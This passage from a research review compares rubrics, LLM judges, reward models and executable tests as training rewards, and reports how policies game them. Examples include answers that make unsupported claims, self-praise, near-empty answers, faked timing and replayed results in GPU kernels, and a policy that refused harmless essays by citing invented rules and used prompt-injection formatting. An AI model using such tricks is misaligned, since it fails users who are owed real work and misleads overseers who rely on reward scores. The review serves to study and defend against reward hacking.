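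The model under test writes a rubric from the question and documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 then uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared in advance. Claude Opus 5 also checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

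One task is to give, as a single percentage, the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention, so the probability can't be estimated from them. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded 15 points for giving one percentage, 15 for not hedging and 20 for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials had taken place. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

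This rubric gives little credit for recognising that the question has no supported answer, and it also treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. Other rubrics gave full marks to attacks consisting only of "3" or "Yes" on questions that required a number or a one-word verdict, while the honest answers scored 10.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven models on 150 of the tasks. They also reported results for 45 hard tasks. They selected these because attackers had already exploited the rubrics of at least two out of three models, so the rates on them are high by design.

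| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| One generic rubric for all tasks | not tested | 64% |
| Rubric based on the certificate | not tested | 0% |

The generic rubric was deliberately bad, rewarding decisive, well-cited answers and penalising hedging. Seven of the eleven models still did no better than it on the hard tasks. The researchers suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria such as "state the threshold" exactly which unsupported claim to make. The perfect result for certificate-based rubrics is less informative, because the certificate behind the rubric also determines whether an answer counts as dishonest.

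Attackers exploited rubrics most often when the evidence was insufficient. For the three Claude models whose results the researchers broke down by task type, attackers exploited 52% to 60% of these rubrics, and none where the question had a false premise. A reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence may help. It reduced exploitation on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

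The exact rates depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the researchers kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the checker. Claude Opus 5 found 15 exploited rubrics, Gemini-3.8-flash found 30, and GPT-5.6-sol found 34. The other two checkers also flagged all 15 that Claude Opus 5 found, but nobody has established which checker is most accurate.

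The attacker also has an advantage over a policy in training, because it can read the rubric. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a milder test on 18 of the hard tasks. A model wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric or trying to exploit it. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer among the five, the rubric never gave its top score to a dishonest one. Reinforcement learning falls between these two tests, since a policy doesn't see the rubric but gets many more than five attempts and learns from every score.

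## Rubrics compared with whole-answer scores and pass/fail tests

Rubrics leave things out and judges misread them, but a developer who gives up rubrics has to use another reward. The alternatives are a reward model trained on preferences, a judge's score for the whole answer or, for tasks such as programming, a test that runs the answer. Policies can game these too, so developers need to know which reward a policy can game least. Most comparisons report only final benchmark scores, which aren't enough to tell. A policy may score higher because it gamed its reward less or because it learned more from the reward.

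### Learned reward models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best answers. They define an answer's true quality as its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A proxy reward gives each answer a score *u*, also from 0 to 1, which depends only on the answer's quality but may put the answers in the wrong order. Training with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the probability of an answer with proxy score *u* by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>u/β</sup>. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

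$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du,$$

where *q*(*u*) is the true quality of the answers that score *u*, and *w*(*u*) is their weight in the trained policy's output, equal to *e*<sup>u/β</sup> divided by the integral of that factor over all scores. The exponential puts most of the weight on the highest scores. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores supplies 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half supplies less than 1%. The formula gives these win rates for three proxies, with optimisation growing stronger from left to right:

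| Proxy's ranking | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 58% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 57% | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Best half in reverse order | 56% | 63% | 60% | 52% |

Reversing the worst half does almost no harm. Reversing the best half produces the familiar curve of over-optimisation.

The argument leaves out much of what makes judges easy to game. In it, the score depends only on quality, so equally good answers always score the same, and padding and flattery can't raise a score. The weight also falls on the answers that the proxy scores highly, good or bad. In the second row of the table, the proxy confuses bad answers only with one another, but a judge that gives full marks to an answer consisting of self-praise puts a bad answer at the top. Ranking the good answers correctly wouldn't prevent the damage.

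A weak policy rarely writes excellent answers to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then reads two strong answers and revises the rubric to distinguish between them. In the full method, the current rubric scores a pool of answers, GPT-4.1 compares the top two, and the process repeats.

One medical prompt describes a girl with a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro each earned 18 of 20 points under the first rubric. The revised rubric included new criteria for recommending urgent imaging and for noting that other nerves might be affected, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. Both new criteria reward an answer for containing something, so a rubric built this way could still encourage padding.

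The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and used GPT-4.1-mini to check answers against the criteria. For comparison, they also trained reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of answers. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 chose the trained policy's answer over that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

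| Reward for medical prompts | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Reward model, great answers | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Reward model, both kinds | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric, one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Rubric, one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric, four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
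| Rubric, four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |

A rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone did no better than a reward model, so the rubric format alone gave no advantage. The reward model trained on great answers and the rubric built from one great pair had the most closely matched data, and the rubric did better on both measures. The best rubrics drew on more and better answers than any of the reward models did. Zhang and colleagues also trained their reward models on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, and they acknowledge that other developers have used millions.

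The longer training runs are more informative about gaming. Policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly in both win rate and benchmark score. When the rubrics were revised with several diverse pairs, the decline came much later. This happened in both medicine and finance, which is good evidence that a better rubric delays over-optimisation. But the researchers show no such curve for a reward model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rubrics delay over-optimisation longer than reward models do.

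The link to the theory is also looser than the title suggests. When two answers were both good, the initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as failures. Four great pairs raised this to 49.2% and four diverse pairs to 47.9%, yet the diverse pairs produced the better policy. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, in order to rule out disagreement between writer and judge. The win rates therefore can't reflect any quality that GPT-4.1 overlooks in both roles.

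*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on instruction following. For each of 130,000 user requests, a large Qwen model read answers of varying quality and wrote weighted yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. The same model then graded two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each question. The researchers trained the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

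Checklists were the only reward that improved scores on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, they raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, compared with 82.0 and 83.5 for two leading reward models. Both reward models made the policy worse on IFEval, which tests checkable constraints such as word limits. However, one of them beat checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation.

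In early experiments, the policy sometimes gamed the checklists by writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, much like the outlines in *OPD Before RL*. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight. It requires an answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and to suit the context. Their final results therefore reflect both the checklists and this added criterion. DPO also gives a policy fewer chances than GRPO to learn to game the judge, because the judge never scores the new answers the policy writes during training.

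### Holistic scores from the same kind of judge

The checklist study made a cleaner comparison by having the same judge score whole answers from 0 to 100 without a checklist. Training on these scores lowered the InFoBench result from 78.1 to 76.1, while training with the checklist raised it to 84.1. Some of the difference may come from small programs that helped grade countable items, such as how often a letter appears. Gunjal and colleagues also found a benchmark gain over Likert scoring, but neither study tracked whether true quality fell as the judge's score rose.

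A rubric can also strengthen a judge's bias. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes work at Meta on "AI slop", or poor machine-written text. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original, reading the pair in both orders. Without a rubric, they preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 generated for the section, they scored the machine-written version higher every time.

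The reason is similar to the problem with presence criteria in medicine. The rubrics listed the paper's specific claims, methods and results. A model that condensed the whole paper into its introduction met most of the criteria, while the human authors lost points for deliberately leaving out details.

The researchers assumed that the published sections were better, so these percentages don't prove that the judges were wrong. *LitReview Arena* (2026) makes this assumption plausible, because experts in that study ranked human drafts of literature reviews first. But a Qwen judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating (a measure based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness, and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. The judge agreed with experts moderately well on whether a review covered the expected papers, but much less on whether the evidence supported its claims.

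Scoring more dimensions doesn't necessarily help. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had a judge score stories on 11 separate scales. On several of them, including originality, the judge gave every machine-written story a perfect score, even though the stories came from different models. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of answers, so a scale on which every answer gets the same score adds no training signal.

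Judges may also give some verdicts without properly weighing the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers given only the rubric's text could partly predict the judge's scores. That alone is a minor problem for training. Some predictability is expected because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and GRPO cancels anything that affects all answers to a prompt equally. More worryingly, judges often kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed the answer or the criterion. A policy can earn credit from such a judge without doing what the criterion requires.

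### Expert-aligned rubrics

Li, Jin and colleagues kept the rubric format but changed how a model writes the criteria. They start with a general instruction for writing rubrics and measure the average gap between the scores of expert-written and machine-written sections. Another model reads the instruction, the gap and the worst failures, then proposes a revision that should widen the gap in the experts' favour. A length limit forces it to merge criteria instead of adding more. In a small trial with 8 papers for training and 5 for validation, the gap on the validation papers went from 4.2 points in favour of the machine-written sections to 2.76 points in favour of the expert-written ones. The revised rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and staying within the section's purpose.

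The researchers then train the policy on these rubrics with reinforcement learning, look for new differences between its writing and the experts', revise the rubrics, and train again until they can no longer find a gap. This risks producing rubrics that detect who wrote a text instead of how good it is. The optimising model is told to avoid superficial clues, but using them would still raise the score it maximises.

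Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on Meta's September announcement, gives results for a policy based on Qwen3.5-27B. The human text scores 10 on each scale. The policy reached 9.60 on paper sections, and its score on stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Its score on Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes the weak Wikipedia result partly to the limits of the training judge. All these scores come from Meta's own learned rubrics, so they are weak evidence that the writing improved by any other standard.

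Human readers made only 38 comparisons. The researchers judged sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 16 times to 2. Readers of stories preferred it 19 times to 1. These margins are too large to be luck and suggest a real improvement over the starting model. But the readers did not compare the policy with the expert originals, or with a policy trained on ordinary rubrics or holistic scores. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", but 38 comparisons with an untrained model are far too little evidence for that claim.

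### How policies game executable tests

When a test runs a program, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the code looks. Suppose a policy must write a function that sorts lists, and the test checks three particular lists. A function that stores the three correct outputs and returns them passes without sorting anything. A judge who read the code would probably notice, but the same judge might accept a broken sorting function that the test would reject, if the code were tidy and a comment said it handled every case.

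Real examples come from training models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The usual task is to replace code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with custom code that gives the same output faster. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found in *Kevin* that their model sometimes copied the PyTorch code, which was correct by definition but no faster. It also wrapped broken kernels in error-handling code that silently switched back to PyTorch. The researchers gave zero reward to any answer containing words typical of these tricks.

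More elaborate tests can be gamed in other ways. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that optimise kernels, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming. The most common trick, used in 259 of them, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required and convert the result back at the end. Another 134 altered the timing functions to report false speeds, and 67 saved correct results during the correctness check and replayed them during the speed test. The benchmark detected these tricks using runtime checks and a language model that read the code.

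### Requiring both a test and a rubric

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, built both kinds of check into the training reward for GPU programs:

$$R = C\,(1-H)\,\min\big((s+0.3)(1+\hat r),\;5\big)$$

*C* is 1 if the program passes the correctness tests and 0 if not. *H* is 1 for a major case of gaming, *s* is the speed relative to the original code, and r̂ is a rubric score between −0.5 and 0.5. The rubric's four parts cover gaming, advanced programming techniques, how much of the original program the new code replaces, and whether the policy followed its instructions.

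Because the formula multiplies these terms, a program that fails the tests gets zero reward, whatever its rubric score. A correct program that runs at the original speed gets 0.65 with the lowest rubric score and 1.95 with the highest, so the rubric score can triple the reward. Viswanathan and colleagues instead average the judge's score with the result of a checking program. An answer that fails the program's check but gets 90 out of 100 from the judge still receives 45 on that item.

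Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of the same model on correctness and speed alone to see what the rubric contributed. GPU programming experts then checked up to 15 attempts at each of 50 tasks for copied PyTorch code and stored outputs.

| Training reward | Tasks with any gaming | Success on the hardest tasks | Average speed on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10 of 50 | 30% | 0.24× |
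| Tests and speed | 16 of 50 | 50% | 0.46× |
| Tests, speed and rubric | 8 of 50 | 90% | 1.50× |

(The paper's text gives 10 instead of 16 for the middle row, but the counts for its three levels of difficulty add up to 16.) This is the most direct evidence in these studies that adding a rubric reduces gaming, since human experts counted the gaming and the two trained models had the same task. With only 50 tasks, though, chance could explain some of the difference between 16 and 8. The combined reward also included the gaming flag, which cancels the whole reward, so the experiment can't show whether the rubric scores helped or whether the flag alone would have been enough.

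The evidence so far does not show that rubrics can replace tests. The strongest evidence that they could comes from *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent explores a code repository and writes a rubric for a proposed bug fix, and a judge applies the rubric without running anything. When one fix passes the real tests and another fails, the passing fix gets the higher rubric score about 89% of the time. The rubrics also reveal faults that the tests miss. But the paper used them to choose among 16 finished fixes, and a policy in training would have far more opportunities to find fixes that the rubrics score wrongly.

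In another experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues used executable tests to select programming exercises of suitable difficulty for training. When a language-model judge selected the exercises instead, the trained policy's average benchmark score fell from 34.0 to 25.0. Tests supplied the training reward in both versions, so the drop shows that the judge was a poor substitute for tests in selecting exercises, but not that a policy gamed the judge.

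None of these studies trained the same policy on a rubric alone and on tests alone, and none compared a rubric with a holistic score from the same judge by training on each until true quality declined. An experiment on programming tasks could make both comparisons by training separate copies of one policy on four rewards: visible tests, a rubric, a holistic score from the same judge, and the tests and rubric together. At regular intervals, researchers would run hidden tests on each copy's code and have programmers inspect it without knowing which reward had produced it.

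## Whether stronger judges and judges that reason resist gaming

Rubrics and whole-answer scores both depend on a judge, so an obvious remedy for gaming is a better judge. A developer can choose a larger model, or one that reasons, meaning that it writes out its thinking before it gives a score. When Mahmoud and colleagues had two models check single criteria, GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, was much harder to exploit than GPT-4o-mini. This gives some reason for optimism, but those runs lasted about 450 steps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, and one policy learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B without training directly on its scores.

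### Judges that imitate a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, adapted the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reward models. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Because all the small judges were trained on scores from the same reference judge, it is easier to attribute differences between them to their size or to reasoning.

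The judges without reasoning learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, learned in two stages. They first imitated GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores, a technique called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching its score *s* with their own score *ŝ*:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

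A judge that was three points off earned a reward of 0.89, and an invalid score earned −1. This second stage, reinforcement learning, mainly taught the judges to produce usable output. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of their verdicts were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself endlessly, and the second stage cut that share to less than 1%.

The researchers then used GRPO to train three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the judges' scores. For the reward, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, so two answers that would both get an 8 could still earn different rewards. At intervals, GPT-OSS-120B graded each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

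### Similar accuracy, opposite results

Liu and colleagues first compared the judges with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of 738 examples. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column describes how GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies trained on each judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference scores late in training |
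|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, shown a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet policies trained with it ended up with far better reference scores. As in *Writing-Zero*, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how well it would work in training.

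All three policies gamed every judge that didn't reason. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their reference scores collapsed. With larger judges, reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse. The KL result is consistent with the findings of Gao and colleagues.

Rubrics also failed to prevent gaming. GPT-OSS-120B wrote one for each prompt, and the judge received it both during its own training and while scoring the policy. The rubrics contained useful information, since they raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still gamed it. This judge gave one score for the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking each criterion separately would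 have helped.

### How the reference judge failed

With the two larger reasoning judges, the training score and the reference score both rose. A developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the policies were improving. The one odd sign was that the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests by citing a rule it had made up to fit each one, then declared the refusal correct. It also arranged the text to blur where the answer ended, which is a form of prompt injection (planting text that a model may mistake for its instructions). The policy used this strategy consistently across these answers.

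One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, and GPT-OSS-120B gave the refusal a 9. In its written reasoning, the judge accepted the invented rule as real and concluded that refusing was therefore the right response. It also considered whether the answer contained adversarial content and decided that it didn't.

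This suggests why reasoning may not protect a judge. A judge that reasons needs grounds for its score, and a policy can learn to supply false ones. The self-praising policies in *OPD Before RL* claimed to have met the criteria, but this policy also replaced the user's request with a rule it could satisfy by doing nothing.

The judge's instructions already contained safeguards against such tricks, because policies in preliminary experiments had tried them. Liu and colleagues then reworded and restructured the instructions and added rules against this particular pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still didn't detect it. In *OPD Before RL*, by contrast, stricter instructions cut the average score roughly in half. One likely reason is that the Llama policy had trained on a judge that already had safeguards, so it earned rewards only for tricks that got past them.

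### A different judge makes the same mistake

Liu and colleagues also tested this policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark used in CHERRL, in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The judge, prompts and judging format all differed from those in training, but the policy still scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of several much larger models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
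|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The policy in the second row trained on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time, which took about six times as long. It learned a somewhat different trick, restating the user's request with extra requirements that its answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, and could then mark down the other answer for ignoring them. On hard prompts, GPT-4.1 scored this small policy's answers much higher than GPT-4.1's own.

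This kind of transfer doesn't always happen. The Qwen policies trained on pointwise judges scored much lower on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B also both come from OpenAI, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the same text would fool another company's judge.

### What agreement with a reference judge can show

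Comparing the two judges' scores reveals gaming only if the reference judge resists the tricks that fool the training judge. When the same trick works on both, both scores rise and the gaming looks like real progress.

A reference score that falls while the training score rises is still good evidence of gaming, but a rising reference score is weak evidence of quality until someone has read the answers. In this case a few minutes of reading would have exposed the problem, because the policy was giving refusals instead of essays. A policy that misled both judges with a plausible but false medical claim would be much harder to catch.

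This also weakens the reassuring result for GPT-OSS-120B in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Their runs ended before the step where the Llama policy's reference score began to rise sharply, although steps in such different set-ups aren't directly comparable. Their judge also checked specific criteria. A groundless refusal can't state the correct dose of a drug, so this trick might earn much less from a medical rubric than from a score for the whole answer.

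### Distillation and reasoning effort

GPT-OSS-120B played no direct part in training the policies, so it is unclear how a policy learned to game it. One clue comes from two reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone, without distilling GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Leaving out distillation lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point. But policies gamed both judges in the usual way, earning high scores from the training judge and low ones from the reference.

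Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to its teacher's reasoning to be effective. Such a judge may also seem effective because it copies its teacher's blind spots along with the reasoning, so that text that fools the judge also fools the teacher. The slow rise in reference scores before the steep climb may have been real improvement, but only the reference judge measured it. The Arena-Hard result suggests that some of the weakness is common to several judges and didn't come from distillation alone.

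A model that taught the training judge is a poor choice of reference judge. A better choice is a model with no connection to the training judge, or several such models.

The researchers also varied how long the judge reasoned. They had GPT-OSS-120B produce shorter reasoning and trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate it.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with the reference |
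|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies gamed the low-effort judge most severely. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge got better reference scores, though on average still below those trained with the high-effort judge. The reference scores again come from GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning may come from policies that had become better at misleading that model.

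Reasoning also did not help enough when the judge was very small. Policies trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked higher and declined less than those trained on its counterpart without reasoning, but they still declined. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. Training a policy used four machines with eight GPUs each, and running the reasoning judge used another four.

### Training collapse on near-empty answers

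*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an earlier training run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged the policy's answers by comparing them with known solutions. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting this as correct.

The task should have been easy because the judge was given the right answer. To see how widespread the problem was, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. A correct judge would reject them all, and the table shows how often each judge accepted them on a set of questions from many subjects.

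| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model was easier to fool, by a very wide margin for Qwen. A judge's general strength is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists this kind of input. o1, which reasons before it answers, had low rates on the first set of questions but accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on a second set. Zhao and colleagues also found that asking ordinary judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

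Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. The judge then only has to compare an answer with the known solution. That isn't possible for essays or research reports, which have no known solution.

They mainly addressed the problem by training a judge on examples of it. Starting from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically announced an approach without carrying it out, so the researchers labelled them all as incorrect. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on the combined data accepted none of the ten responses on the first set of questions, none of which were in its training examples. Its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with people's as closely as before, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

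The extra examples account for only part of this improvement. On the first set, a judge trained on the original 160,000 answers alone accepted the ten responses only 0.1% of the time. The extra examples helped more clearly on the second set, where they cut the acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%.

Later work suggests that this repair is useful but narrow. A collapse like this may be uncommon, since the small policy that Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained almost never wrote such patterns on its own. Training a judge on a whole class of empty answers should also work better than blocking one phrase, which only briefly delayed gaming in their experiments. But that training wouldn't prepare a judge for the Llama policy's long, elaborate refusals, which Liu and colleagues discovered only by training a policy for about a thousand steps.

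### Strong models as judges of research

A judge can also fail because the work is too hard for it to evaluate, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was highly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

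The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. Every other model scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. With only 92 pairs, even the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. No other model improved consistently. The models made some familiar mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

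The comparison with people is less one-sided than it looks, because the 77% applies to clear cases after researchers had discussed them. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore had no stable expert preference for a judge to match on most pairs of proposals, and a developer training a policy to write better proposals would have the same problem.

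Other tests also find that current models are weak judges of research ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models propose 415 small experiments and rank them by how worthwhile they were. Their top choices were better than random picks, but not clearly better than the first experiment the model had written. Other models assessed the experiments' value, so this result may also reflect their mistakes.

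Training on expert preferences can make a judge more accurate. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that leading reward models scored between 49% and 55% when predicting which of two research ideas a scientist would rate higher for novelty, feasibility or probability. A Qwen3-14B model trained on scientists' own ratings reached 62% to 69% in biology, which exceeded the agreement among the scientists. These results suggest it would be a better judge of a fixed set of ideas, but they don't show whether it would resist gaming as a training reward, since the judges that Liu and colleagues trained without reasoning also did well on a fixed set.

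## Penalising a known bias such as length

A developer who can't find a judge that resists gaming may still know one bias of the judge they use. If it scores long answers too highly, the obvious fix is to estimate how many points the extra length earns and subtract them. This usually shortens the answers, but it can also change them in unintended ways.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Researchers developed most of these corrections for reward models trained on human preferences. In a simple version, they take a fixed set of answers, measure the length and other surface features of each one, and use linear regression to estimate how much the score rises with length when the other features stay the same. They then subtract that part:

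$$R' = R - g\,\phi$$

Here *R* is the original reward, φ is the answer's length, and *g* is the estimated number of points each unit of length adds. For example, if every 100 tokens add 0.5 points, a 400-token answer loses 2 points and a 100-token answer loses 0.5. A developer can also choose the size of the penalty by hand instead of using regression.

If the researchers repeat the regression on the same answers with the corrected reward, the effect of length is exactly zero and the effects of the other features are unchanged. The arithmetic guarantees this result, so it can't be used to predict what a policy will do when it trains on that reward.

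Some early methods were more elaborate. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together to predict human preferences. The main one had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, so that it would learn crude patterns such as length and the main model would learn the rest. They discarded the small model before training the policy.

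*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addressed more than length by adding comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts. An answer to the right question always beat an answer to the wrong one, and two answers to the wrong question tied, regardless of length or formatting. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with it won 52.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that adjusts for length, up from 33.5%. Neither result measures whether the policy became more confident or more flattering.

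### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Removing one bias can shift a policy towards another feature that the developer wasn't watching. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, name this problem and demonstrate it with a length penalty. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on a reward with two parts:

$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

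*R*<sub>RM</sub> is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another must score 4 points higher on the reward model to match it after the penalty. The researchers tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

| Average result | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
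| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

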